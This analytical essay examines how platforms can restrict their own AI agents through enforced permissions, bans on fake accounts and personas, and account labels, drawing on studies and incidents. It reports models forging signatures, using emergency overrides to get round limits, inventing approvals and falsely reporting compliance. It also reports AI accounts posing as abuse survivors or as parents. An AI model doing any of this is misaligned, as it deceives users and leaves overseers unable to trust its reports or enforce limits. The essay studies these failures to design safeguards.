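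These are stress tests that force a conflict in every task, so the percentages do not predict how often a deployed agent would break a rule. Li and colleagues make this point about their own results. But training could make matters worse, as it did when El and Zou trained one of their models to win likes.

Uppala compared an instruction with a limit. He wrote 200 tasks in which the most tempting tool belonged to a department the agent had no right to act for. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and banned all others, three models still chose a forbidden tool in 4.0%, 11.5% and 37.0% of tasks, but the rate was zero with the proxy in place.

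A model can't call a tool that the proxy withholds, so the zero follows from the design and isn't really an experimental finding. The other figures probably overstate the danger, because Uppala required the models to call some tool and didn't let them decline. But even the most obedient model broke the explicit list in eight of 200 tasks, which is too often for an action that must never happen.

### Limits with a way around them

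A limit can also fail, usually because the company has left another way to do the same thing. Many of the tools in Lee and colleagues' test had an emergency option for when the normal procedure was blocked. The documents explained when staff could use it, but the software only required a reason. Using this option was the most common way to break a rule, accounting for 52 of the 178 violations the researchers examined closely.

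In one run, Google's Gemma 4 26B needed a missing signature before it could release 14 orders. It tried to sign under a colleague's name, and the tool rejected the signature. The agent then released the orders through the emergency override. The tool enforced the limit on identity, but only an instruction restricted when the agent could use the override.

Another model, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, added a note to a regulatory return claiming that the chief financial officer had approved it by email. He had not approved it, and the model used an override to submit the return. An approval protects users only if the agent can't write it, so the check must read the decision from the approver's own account.

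Muse Glimmer's violations also show why the check, not the agent, must produce the log. In 12 of the 19 violations that the researchers examined, the model wrote in its final report that it had complied. A company that relied on its agent's own reports would have missed most of these violations.

### Guardrails on MoltBook

Wilson and colleagues' study of MoltBook also tested what its title calls guardrails, but these were instructions in a text file that the agent loaded at the start of each session. The file told two agents to post only if the contribution was necessary, accurate and safe, to think carefully before joining new communities, and to do nothing when in doubt. It told two others to act freely. Only one agent in each pair kept its memory between sessions.

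| Agent | Rules | Memory | Communities it posted in | Question marks per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | Act freely | Yes | 8 | 18.6 |
| Drifter | Act freely | No | 5 | 5.1 |
| Sentinel | Be cautious | Yes | 4 | 5.0 |
| Ghost | Be cautious | No | 11 | 5.3 |
| Control | Default | Default | 8 | 7.8 |

The cautious rules had no consistent effect on how widely the agents took part. Sentinel posted in half as many communities as Maverick, which had the same memory but more freedom. Ghost, under the same cautious rules as Sentinel, spread further than any other agent in the study. Wilson and colleagues suggest this was because Ghost had no memory and so formed no attachment to particular communities. The study had only one agent in each condition, so the difference could also be due to chance.

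Another file may have weakened the caution. It contained instructions for every agent to comment on posts in every session, upvote what it found interesting and follow agents whose posts it had often upvoted. Ghost therefore had one instruction to do nothing when in doubt and another to take part every 20 minutes, and the model had to reconcile them.

The agents also faced real limits on their actions. They had no permission to edit the files that described their personalities, and when they reached MoltBook's rate limits, their sessions produced no visible posts. The study did not measure deception, so it can't show whether cautious instructions would stop an agent from posing as a person.

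### What a limit costs

Removing actions can never raise the best score an agent could achieve. Let A be the original action space, A′ the smaller one that the check permits, and R(p) the number of replies that a plan p brings in. If A′ ⊆ A, then

max R(p) over plans in A′ ≤ max R(p) over plans in A.

Every plan that the agent could carry out under A′ was already open to it under A, so the limit cannot raise the best possible score. It lowers that score if all of the best plans need a forbidden action, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

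The result concerns the best plan, which real agents often fail to find. A shorter list of options can help a weak agent. In Uppala's tests on ordinary tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 77.9% with the instruction and 82.1% with the filtered list of tools, although Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The inequality also covers only the chosen target, so a limit that lowers the number of replies may still leave members better off.

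An agent can respond to a limit by switching to a different harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the gardening agent has 100 actions a day and must add 150 replies. On average, a question from its labelled account adds 0.8 replies, a comment under a human persona adds 2.0, and promoting an angry post adds 1.6.

| What the check permits | Most replies possible in a day | Does the agent reach 150? |
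|---|---|---|
| All three actions | 200 | Yes, with 75 persona comments |
| No personas | 160 | Yes, with 94 promotions |
| No personas, and at most 20 approved promotions | 96 | No |

With no restrictions, the agent reaches its target with 75 persona comments. If the company bars personas, the agent can still reach it with 94 promotions. Members no longer see comments from an invented gardener, but they see far more angry posts. The ban lowers the best possible score from 200 to 160, but a manager who checks only whether the agent meets its target would not notice the drop.

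Adding harmless questions to the mix barely helps, because the agent still needs at least 88 promotions to reach 150 replies. Capping promotions but not personas wouldn't help either, since the agent could go back to its 75 comments. The company has to restrict both. The agent's best plan is then 20 promotions, worth 32 replies, and 80 questions, worth 64. That totals 96 replies, 54 short of its target.

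The company can now accept a lower target or look for an honest action that draws more replies. Questions that drew about 1.5 replies each would close the gap. It could also raise the cap, which might be a strong temptation because each promotion that replaces a question adds 0.8 replies, and 68 more would bring the agent back to 150.

Real numbers would be less tidy, because the ninetieth angry post of the day would probably draw fewer replies than the first. The example also assumes that the check can recognise a persona comment. Software can easily distinguish opening an account from promoting a post, but a labelled question and a story about last summer's lost tomatoes may both be calls to the same posting tool, with different text. Progent can match patterns in text, so a rule could catch "I am a nurse", but it would miss "I lost mine too". A platform would need another model to judge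 the wording, and that model would make mistakes, so Uppala's guarantee of zero would no longer apply.

### X's table for outside developers

X's *Developer Guidelines* contain a public table of what automated accounts may do. The main rules, including some from elsewhere in the guidelines, are these:

| Action | X's rule |
|---|---|
| Like a post | Only when a user directly initiates it |
| Reply | Only if the user engaged first, and once per interaction |
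| Reply with AI-generated text | Only with prior approval from X |
| Send a private message | Only after the user has messaged first |
| Follow accounts | No bulk, aggressive or automated following |
| Run several accounts | Only if they serve different purposes |
| Impersonate a human | Never, even with approval for AI replies |

Automated accounts must also carry an "Automated" label, name their operator and stop when a user asks them to. These rules would exclude the invented gardener and her crowd of supporters. They do not address promoting or demoting other people's posts in the feed, the action that replaced the persona in the example. The closest equivalent is hiding replies, which X's *Automation rules* forbid users and developers to automate.

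Much of this table is closer to an instruction than a limit. *Not all who are bots are evil* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a platform's written policies from its mechanisms, which include limits built into the software. It found, using documents from 2020 and 2021, that Telegram required the word "bot" in the names of automated accounts, while Twitter asked developers to disclose their bots but did not clearly define a mechanism for doing so. X now provides the label, but developers have to switch it on. The guidelines list suspension as a penalty for violations and mention rate limits, but they do not specify which of the table's rows X's servers enforce before an action goes through.

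X's *Developer Guidelines* and *Automation rules* address outside developers, and it is unclear how they apply to X's own chatbot, Grok. The *Developer Guidelines* mention Grok only to exempt it from the ban on using X's data to train AI. The *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, are "primarily intended for developers", but some of them apply to "all automated activity on X". They also require X's written approval for any AI reply bot. Read literally, this requirement would cover Grok, so X would be approving its own agent.

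Neither document names Grok as a reply bot or exempts it from the rules on replies, so the two don't establish which restrictions apply to it. X may have other rules for Grok, public or internal. When Grok answers people who tag it, it behaves much as the table requires of an outside bot, but this doesn't show whether X's servers would block Grok from replying uninvited or liking a post on its own.

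## What does barring new accounts and personas prevent?

X's rules for outside developers restrict running several accounts and ban impersonating a human. These rules prevent different deceptions, so a platform that wants to restrain its own agent needs both.

Barring new accounts stops the agent from posing as several people. With only one account, the gardening agent can't stage a quarrel among six members, agree with itself or vote for its own post five times. Barring personas stops it from gaining authority by claiming a job, illness, identity or experience it doesn't have. The account limit alone doesn't prevent this, because an agent with one account can still write that blight killed its tomatoes.

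### Rules that someone could test

"Behave authentically" gives an auditor nothing to check. A platform could use more exact rules, such as these:

| Bar | Rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The agent acts through one account, which the company assigns | Every action in the log carries the same account number |
| Accounts | The agent can't open accounts | A trial request to open one fails |
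| Accounts | The agent can't act through dormant accounts or users' accounts | Trial requests fail |
| Accounts | Only one of the company's agents joins any discussion | No thread contains posts from two of them |
| Personas | The agent never claims a human body, family, job, identity or experience | Reviewers find no such claim in a random sample of its posts |
| Personas | The agent never denies being software | It answers truthfully when testers ask |

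The rule on dormant accounts matters because an old account has a history and perhaps a good reputation, which make it more convincing than a new one. Without the rule on discussions, a company could still produce a fake crowd by running six agents with one account each. Even a single account can usually vote, and other members will read its vote as a member's opinion, so the company may want to remove the agent's ability to vote too.

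The persona rule allows agents to use the word "I". An agent that writes "I found three articles about blight" may be telling the truth, but one that writes "I lost my whole crop" can't be, because it is software.

Platforms already limit how many accounts a person may have, though loosely. According to Integrity Institute's *Limit account volume*, most accept two per person and don't want anyone to have more than ten. Platforms that strictly enforce a limit send a code to the user's phone and cap the number of accounts per phone number. Platforms tolerate some extra accounts because people can have good reasons for them, such as a gay teenager whose family is unsupportive. An agent has no such reason, and the company knows who is behind the agent's account, so a permission check can enforce the limit exactly.

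### How much a persona helps a machine pass as human

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, measured how much a persona helps an AI system pass as human. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants, and analysed 1,023 games.

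OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played with one of two prompts. The plain prompt contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, and some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 56% and 38%. Guessing would have produced 50%, so GPT-4.5 with a persona seemed human more often than the real people did.

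The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 28% to 69% among students and from 42% to 76% among Prolific participants. Other personas may have a smaller effect, because Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after it did best in an exploratory comparison of five.

Both prompts told the model to pass as human, so the experiment shows what a character adds to an agent that is already trying to deceive. It also doesn't separate the effect of the character's manner from the effect of any claims about its life. If slang and shyness caused most of the effect, a ban on false claims of experience would leave much of it in place. A platform could hardly ban "sounding human", because reviewers couldn't apply that rule consistently.

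Users can't be expected to protect themselves by asking good questions. The interrogators knew that one of the two they were questioning was a machine, and asking about human experiences was still among their least effective strategies. People on a social network usually don't know that a machine is present. The interrogators did better when they said something bizarre and watched the reaction, but few people would try that on a stranger who had just offered them sympathy.

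### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Outside researchers ran the best-known test of AI personas on a real social network. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment.

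The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In a statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the forum's moderators also listed accounts posing as a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

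*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, describes a system that randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's past posts. In the third, a model trained on comments that had already changed minds on the forum wrote the replies. The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post, a language model picked one through a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay.

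Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The draft claims these success rates:

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI that also had the author's personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI trained on past successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

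No peer-reviewed version of these results exists. The draft covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts answered, because it excludes posts that later disappeared. If people who changed their minds were more or less likely than others to delete their posts, the rates are wrong. The comparison with ordinary users is also lopsided, because it sets the best of 16 draft replies against whatever people wrote.

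Even if the rates are right, they don't show what the personas contributed. No treatment varied whether the agents used invented identities, and the draft doesn't mention them. It did test giving the agents personal information about the post's author, which made almost no difference. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 of the comments to describe how the agents used identity to gain authority, but the comments alone can't show whether the same arguments would have worked without the invented identities. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with that comparison. Jones and Bergen's study is therefore better evidence that personas matter, although it measured whether people took a model for human, not whether they believed what it said.

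The team created 34 accounts. According to Administrata's repost of 404 Media's report, Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of them, hiding their posts without telling the account holder. The moderators listed the other 13 as still active. Forum members, however, never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, according to the draft.

A bar on new accounts would have made these personas harder to keep up. The system posted only one winning reply per post, so it didn't need several accounts to reply to the same post, but it did spread its identities over many accounts. If a single account had claimed to be a rape survivor one day and a trauma counsellor the next, its posting history would have looked very odd.

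The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, complained to the university and told the forum about it on 26 April. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Lee calling the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers then decided not to publish. They also apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

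Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, thought the experiment had harmed the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots. This suspicion also falls on real people. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, lists a Reddit thread by a user of the dating app Bumble whose match mistook them for a bot and stopped replying.

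### One labelled account and an imaginary child

Meta's own agent has also falsely claimed human experience. In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group asked whether anyone had experience of New York City's gifted programmes with a child who was both gifted and disabled. An account named "Meta AI" answered, "I have a child who is also 2e" (short for "twice exceptional"), and praised a particular school.

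404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* verified the post and found the chatbot's answer ranked above every other comment. The chatbot later apologised and said it had no "personal experiences or children". Discover Magazine's *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities* describes a similar case in a group near Boston for swapping unwanted things, where the chatbot offered a "gently used" camera and a nearly new air conditioner, neither of which existed.

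A bar on new accounts would have allowed both replies. In the parents' group, the agent used one account with Meta's name on it and didn't pose as several people. But when the parent asked for experience, the agent replied with experience it had made up. Only a bar on personas would have forbidden that, or the biography of Liv, a labelled Meta persona described as a "momma of 2".

Neither report suggests that Meta wanted its agent to pose as a parent, and the question was one for parents to answer. A company could avoid some of these cases by keeping its agent away from questions that ask for personal experience, which the agent doesn't have. Software would still have to recognise such questions, but could do so before the agent wrote anything.

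### Why the persona bar leaks

Unlike the account bar, the persona bar needs a model or a person to judge the wording of each post, and either will make mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent writes 10,000 posts a day and 100 of them falsely present it as human. A checking model that catches 95% of these misses five. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 honest posts, it blocks 198 of them, about twice the number of false posts it stops. The company could make the checker more lenient, but then more false posts would get through.

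Five false claims a day become more of a problem if the company rewards the agent for replies during training. A blocked post gets no replies, but a false claim that the checker misses may get many. Training would then favour claims that the checker tends to miss, such as "those of us who lost plants last summer". The company could counter this by penalising the agent for any violation it discovers later, and by auditing posts with a second checker that isn't used in training.

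Human reviewers can also miss false claims or let them pass. In the Zurich study, a researcher read every comment before it was posted, to screen out harmful or unethical material, yet a comment falsely presented as a rape survivor's story still appeared. Reviewers need to know that inventing a personal history is a violation even when the comment seems kind or useful.

### Speaking through real people

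Barring new accounts and personas restricts what the agent posts from its own account, so it doesn't stop a real user from posting the agent's words. People already discuss this kind of ghostwriting on dating forums. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) maps 2,716 posts and comments about AI from a Reddit dating forum. It finds one cluster about men who use AI to write messages to women and another about people who use it to write their profiles. Some posters wondered what happens when two people meet and one of them is nothing like their messages.

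Those users had chosen to ask a chatbot for help. A platform could offer the same help unasked by showing suggested comments under a post. Suppose the gardening agent suggests "I lost mine too" and 40 members tap to send it. The thread now shows 40 real accounts agreeing in words that one system wrote, and some of those members may not have lost, or even grown, any tomatoes. The suggestions therefore bring back both false numbers and false standing, even with no fake accounts.

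The company could forbid suggestions that state facts about the user's life unless the user has already typed those facts. It could also exclude comments the agent drafted from the reply count it uses to judge the agent. The agent would then gain less from filling the thread with its own words, though it could still benefit from the replies those comments attract.

An agent could also get around these restrictions by paying creators. With a budget and a messaging tool, it could pay a popular gardener to start an argument about peat. Her account and experience would be real, and her followers would be wrong only about whom she was posting for. This case is hypothetical, but the company can easily rule it out by not giving the agent any means to pay or recruit people.

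### Are some personas legitimate?

A ban on every persona would also remove characters that people knowingly choose to talk to and that don't have to deceive anyone. An agent might run a fantasy game as a dragon, teach Spanish as a tutor called Lucía, or give a shoe company's account a cheerful tone.

In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass for people "counterfeit people". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him describing them as the most dangerous artefacts in human history and saying that the law must forbid anyone to create them. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023) quotes more of his argument, which is that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that citizens may end up consenting to their own subjugation if powerful companies and governments can use counterfeit people to capture their attention and exploit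 their fears.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist, but Dennett's distinction is useful even if he exaggerates the danger. A counterfeit has to pass for the real thing, so the dragon isn't one, because nobody takes it for a person. His argument does apply to the imaginary parent on Facebook, if readers believed the parent was real.

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) offer a way to decide how far a restriction should go, though they address a different problem, platforms blocking AI agents that users have authorised to act for them. They argue that a platform should restrict such agents only in response to a concrete risk that it can show through real incidents or safety tests. The restriction must also serve its stated aim, be the least restrictive way to achieve it, and do more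 good than harm.

A ban on all characters fails this test, because a ban on false claims of human identity or experience would protect users about as well and still allow the dragon. The narrower ban passes more easily, because such claims have already appeared in the Facebook reply and the Zurich comments, and an agent loses little legitimate value if it can't claim to have a child. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot could add new arguments to a debate even when it identified itself as AI, so at least some useful work doesn't require posing as a human.

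The principle applies imperfectly to a platform's own agents. Pattison and colleagues give agents the benefit of the doubt because each one exercises a right that its user already has. When a platform's agent joins a thread uninvited, no user has sent it, so the company should have to justify the agent's presence. The case for leniency is stronger when a user opens a private chat with a character. Pattison and colleagues also accept that some places, such as support groups, may have good reason to exclude AI agents altogether, though they want platforms to treat these as exceptions and justify each one. The parents' group could plausibly qualify as an exception, and the moderators of r/changemyview already describe their forum as "a decidedly human space".

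Even openly fictional characters can confuse people. The Reddit threads listed in *RealityTest* include several in which users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, ask whether they are talking to a bot or a human. These few threads can't establish how common the confusion is, but they are a reason to attach conditions to the exception. The user should start the conversation, and the character should stay out of shared threads and drop the role when someone sincerely asks what it is.

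Its backstory also shouldn't include anything that someone could mistake for a qualification. The dragon can say it is 900 years old. Lucía can correct a student's Spanish, but shouldn't claim to have grown up in Seville, because the student might believe it and trust the corrections more.

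## Does labelling the agent's account work?

A label can stop users from mistaking an agent for a person, but it does much less to reduce the agent's influence on them. In recent experiments, AI-written arguments were about as persuasive to people who knew AI had written them as to people who didn't. Labels seem to matter more when an agent depends on people treating it as human, such as when it offers sympathy or asks for cooperation.

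A platform that bars its agents from adopting personas still needs to label their accounts. If an agent called Rosie chats about compost in a gardening group, members will probably assume it is human, even if it never claims to be.

### Choosing a label

Users mostly come across an agent's posts in a feed or a thread. If the label is only on the agent's profile, they have to go there to see it, which they may not do for a single comment. A label beside the account's name appears with every post and in screenshots. Both kinds disappear if someone copies only the text, so the company could also have the agent identify itself in its replies. Olejnik points out in *Filling social media with indistinguishable AI-bots is illegal with EU AI Act* that blind users need a version their software can read aloud.

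The wording determines which deceptions a label can correct. Suppose a fictional company, GardenNet, scores its agent on replies:

| Label beside the agent's name | What users learn | What they can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The account is software | Who runs it, and why |
| AI, run by GardenNet | GardenNet runs the software | What GardenNet wants from it |
| AI, run by GardenNet to increase replies | The agent has a reply target | Which of its posts serve the target and not the reader |

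If GardenNet ran several agents, each label would also have to name the system behind them, so that users don't count them as independent voices.

Vague wording makes a label less useful. In May 2024 Meta began labelling synthetic content "Made with AI", and many creators were surprised to find the label on content with only minor AI edits. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta then changed the wording to "AI info", which covers content either made or edited with AI. A user who sees "AI info" can't tell whether a model generated the whole picture or only removed a lamp post from it. An agent's posts don't raise this problem, because a model writes all of them.

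The company must also decide who applies the label. For accounts it doesn't run, a platform relies on the account holder to declare AI use or on its own systems to detect it, and both can fail. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* describes an AI-generated Facebook post about a conflict. The post received more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but Meta didn't review it until the Board, which rules on Meta's content decisions, took up the case. Meta then said the post did not need an AI label.

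A company doesn't need to detect its own agent to label it. It assigned the agent's account, and the software that publishes the agent's posts can attach a label to each one that the model cannot remove. Meta already does something similar with its AI tools, and says that posts people create with them and share on Facebook, Instagram or Threads may be labelled automatically. Meta (2025) also announced that when its advertising tools put a photorealistic AI-generated person in an ad, the label would appear beside the word "Sponsored" rather than behind a menu. If a platform's own agent has no label, the company has either decided against one or failed to check that the agent had one.

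### Reddit's [App] label

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts using automation in permitted ways would carry an [App] label. Developers can register their bots to get the label, and Reddit also notifies accounts it has identified as automated. Reddit marks apps built with its own developer tools "Developer Platform App" and all others "App". Neither label shows who operates the account or what it is for.

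Reports differ on where users see the label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, Reddit used to label the content that apps posted, but from 31 March 2026 it labelled their account profiles instead. Social Media Today describes the label as part of the username, which would keep it visible in a thread. If the label appears only on the profile, the change made bots harder to recognise in threads, even though it extended labelling to more of them.

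The label applies to accounts, not text, so a comment that a chatbot wrote carries no label if a member pastes it in. The scheme therefore doesn't stop an agent from posting through real people's accounts. PPC Land (2026) reports that Huffman called AI-assisted writing annoying but declined to regulate it across the site, although individual communities can set their own rules.

The opposite error is possible too. A moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for routine tasks could end up with an [App] label. Reddit encourages people to keep automation on a separate account, which would avoid this.

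### Meta's labels on Instagram and Facebook

On 31 August 2026 Instagram replaced its optional "AI creator" label with one that reads "AI-generated profile". According to Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, an Instagram spokesperson said users disliked finding out late that a person on a profile was AI-generated. The labelling rule applies when the person featured "was generated or substantially created with AI", in Instagram's words as quoted by Net Influencer.

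TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* reports that the label appears on the profile and beside any post that has no other AI label. Profiles that adopt it keep their reach, while those that don't may lose their place in Instagram's recommendations, such as Reels and Explore, until they add the label or win an appeal. Account holders therefore have a reason to add the label, at least if they think Instagram would catch them without it.

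Meta extended this approach on 2 December 2026. Facebook Pages that feature an AI-generated person now carry the label "AI-generated Page". On both services, users must also label any image, video or audio recording that someone could reasonably mistake for a real one. Cartoons and minor edits are exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*. An unlabelled post can still reach the account's followers, but Meta won't recommend it to anyone else. If an account repeatedly breaks the rule, Meta can stop recommending any of its posts.

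Meta admits that its technology will miss some content, as Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* notes. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rules well, given how much AI content is already on its services.

These rules target realistic media and invented faces. An agent that posted only text, with no face in its profile picture, could tell a group that it was a retired nurse without falling under either rule as reported.

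### Do the schemes cover the company's own agents?

| Scheme | What needs a label | Penalty for leaving it off | Company's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, March 2026 | Automated accounts | Restriction or ban | Not mentioned |
| Instagram, August 2026 | Profiles featuring an AI-generated person | Loss of recommendations | Not mentioned |
| Facebook and Instagram, December 2026 | Realistic AI images, video and audio | Loss of recommendations | Not mentioned |

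Reports on the three schemes discuss creators, brands and developers, but none mentions agents that Reddit or Meta runs. This fits a wider pattern in platform policies. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covers the published policies of 40 social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. About two-thirds had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Some had rules for the output of their built-in AI tools, but people use those tools to make their own posts, which is different from the company posting through an agent.

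Read literally, some labelling rules would apply to a company's own agents. An account that Reddit automated would need an [App] label. Liv, a fictional mother of two whose profile Meta ran, would have needed an "AI-generated profile" label. Her existing label, "AI managed by Meta", was more informative because it named the operator. The "AI-generated profile" rule wouldn't cover the Meta AI account on Threads, because that account doesn't feature an invented person.

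The penalties don't work as well for platform-operated agents. Losing recommendations is a serious threat to an influencer, but Meta would have to impose that penalty on its own product.

Account labels also don't cover systems that act without an account. Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether posts comply with a community's rules, according to The Next Web (2026). If such a system hides a post without writing anything, users see no account name and therefore no label. A notice on the hidden post would be more useful to its author.

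### Sales and cooperation in 2019

Early experiments suggested that disclosure could remove most of a bot's effect on people. Luo and colleagues (2019) found that telling customers before a sales call that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) reported that bots became worse at getting people to cooperate once people knew they were dealing with bots, even though the bots behaved cooperatively.

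*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes the second result as part of a recurring "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. But in a setting where participants received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation and the partner's label did not.

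Both 2019 experiments came before people routinely talked to language models. Someone who was shocked then to find a machine on the phone might not mind now, so the 80% figure is a poor forecast of how much a label would reduce an agent's effectiveness today.

### Political arguments with and without a label

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested labels on written arguments. In July 2024 they recruited Americans through Prolific and kept 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message came with a label attributing it to an expert AI model, a label attributing it to a human policy expert, or no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before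 and after reading.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). The label may therefore have had a small effect, but it almost certainly didn't remove most of the persuasion. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

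The label did change what people believed about the author. Without a label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% correctly thought AI had written it, but readers were persuaded just as much as those who saw no label. This is the clearest evidence that a label can correct a deception about who wrote a message without making the message less persuasive.

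The result may not hold for every kind of message. The texts relied on evidence and expert opinion, which can be convincing whoever presents them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI labels on more personal, human-sounding appeals, which are what an agent posing as a fellow gardener would write. The texts also covered policies on which few people had firm views.

Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI rather than from humans. In another, people liked vaccine messages less if they thought AI had written them. But people can dislike a message and still change their minds, so Gallegos and colleagues measured support for the policy directly.

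### A label in a live conversation

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran the test with conversations instead of written messages. In late July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and hide that aim. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive in an earlier experiment.

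One group got no label. A second saw a card bearing the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the chat, and a banner that stayed on screen throughout. A third saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion. This card gave the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and said it had been told to hide its goal.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
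|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI generated" | 13.1 points |
| "AI generated", with the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label had no measurable effect on persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points, a threshold they had set in advance. Of the participants shown the label, 97.8% remembered it, so they hadn't overlooked it.

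Participants had little to learn from the label, though. Between 98% and 99% of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the group without a label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a label corrects a mistake, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their results don't settle whether labels are useful in feeds, where users may not know who or what wrote a post. Gallegos and colleagues' study is more informative on that point, because most of its readers who saw no label did not identify the author as AI.

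### Arguments and sympathy

The 2019 results and the newer ones are easier to reconcile if an agent can influence people in different ways. The strength of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who makes it. Whether people cooperate depends much more on who or what their partner is, because they may feel that they owe something to a person who has been fair to them but not to a program.

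Labelling probably affects sympathy more like it affects cooperation. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites a study titled *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*.

In the gardening group, a list of blight-resistant tomatoes would be just as useful with a label, but a post saying "I know how you feel, I lost mine too" would lose most of its appeal because readers would know that the agent hadn't lost anything. A label should therefore remove some of what an agent gains by posing as a member, even if its factual posts remain just as persuasive. None of these experiments counted replies in a real online community, so the size of this effect is unknown.

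### Disclosing what the agent is for

A more informative label can reduce influence. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group, disclosing the chatbot's goal and instructions cut persuasion roughly in half, with an estimated reduction for all 60 policies. Participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't become noticeably angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it.

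The card disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants also had to stay for at least two exchanges, whereas on a real platform some people would leave as soon as they read such a warning. Others might stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found a similar effect for an interface that exposes an AI agent's manipulative tactics. People who saw the disclosures changed their beliefs less and were less inclined to rely on the agent's advice, by about half a standard deviation. Everyone learned the agent's true incentive at the end, but people who had seen no disclosures during the conversation still rated its advice more highly than those who had. A platform that reveals an agent's purpose only after users complain would probably not undo all of the agent's influence.

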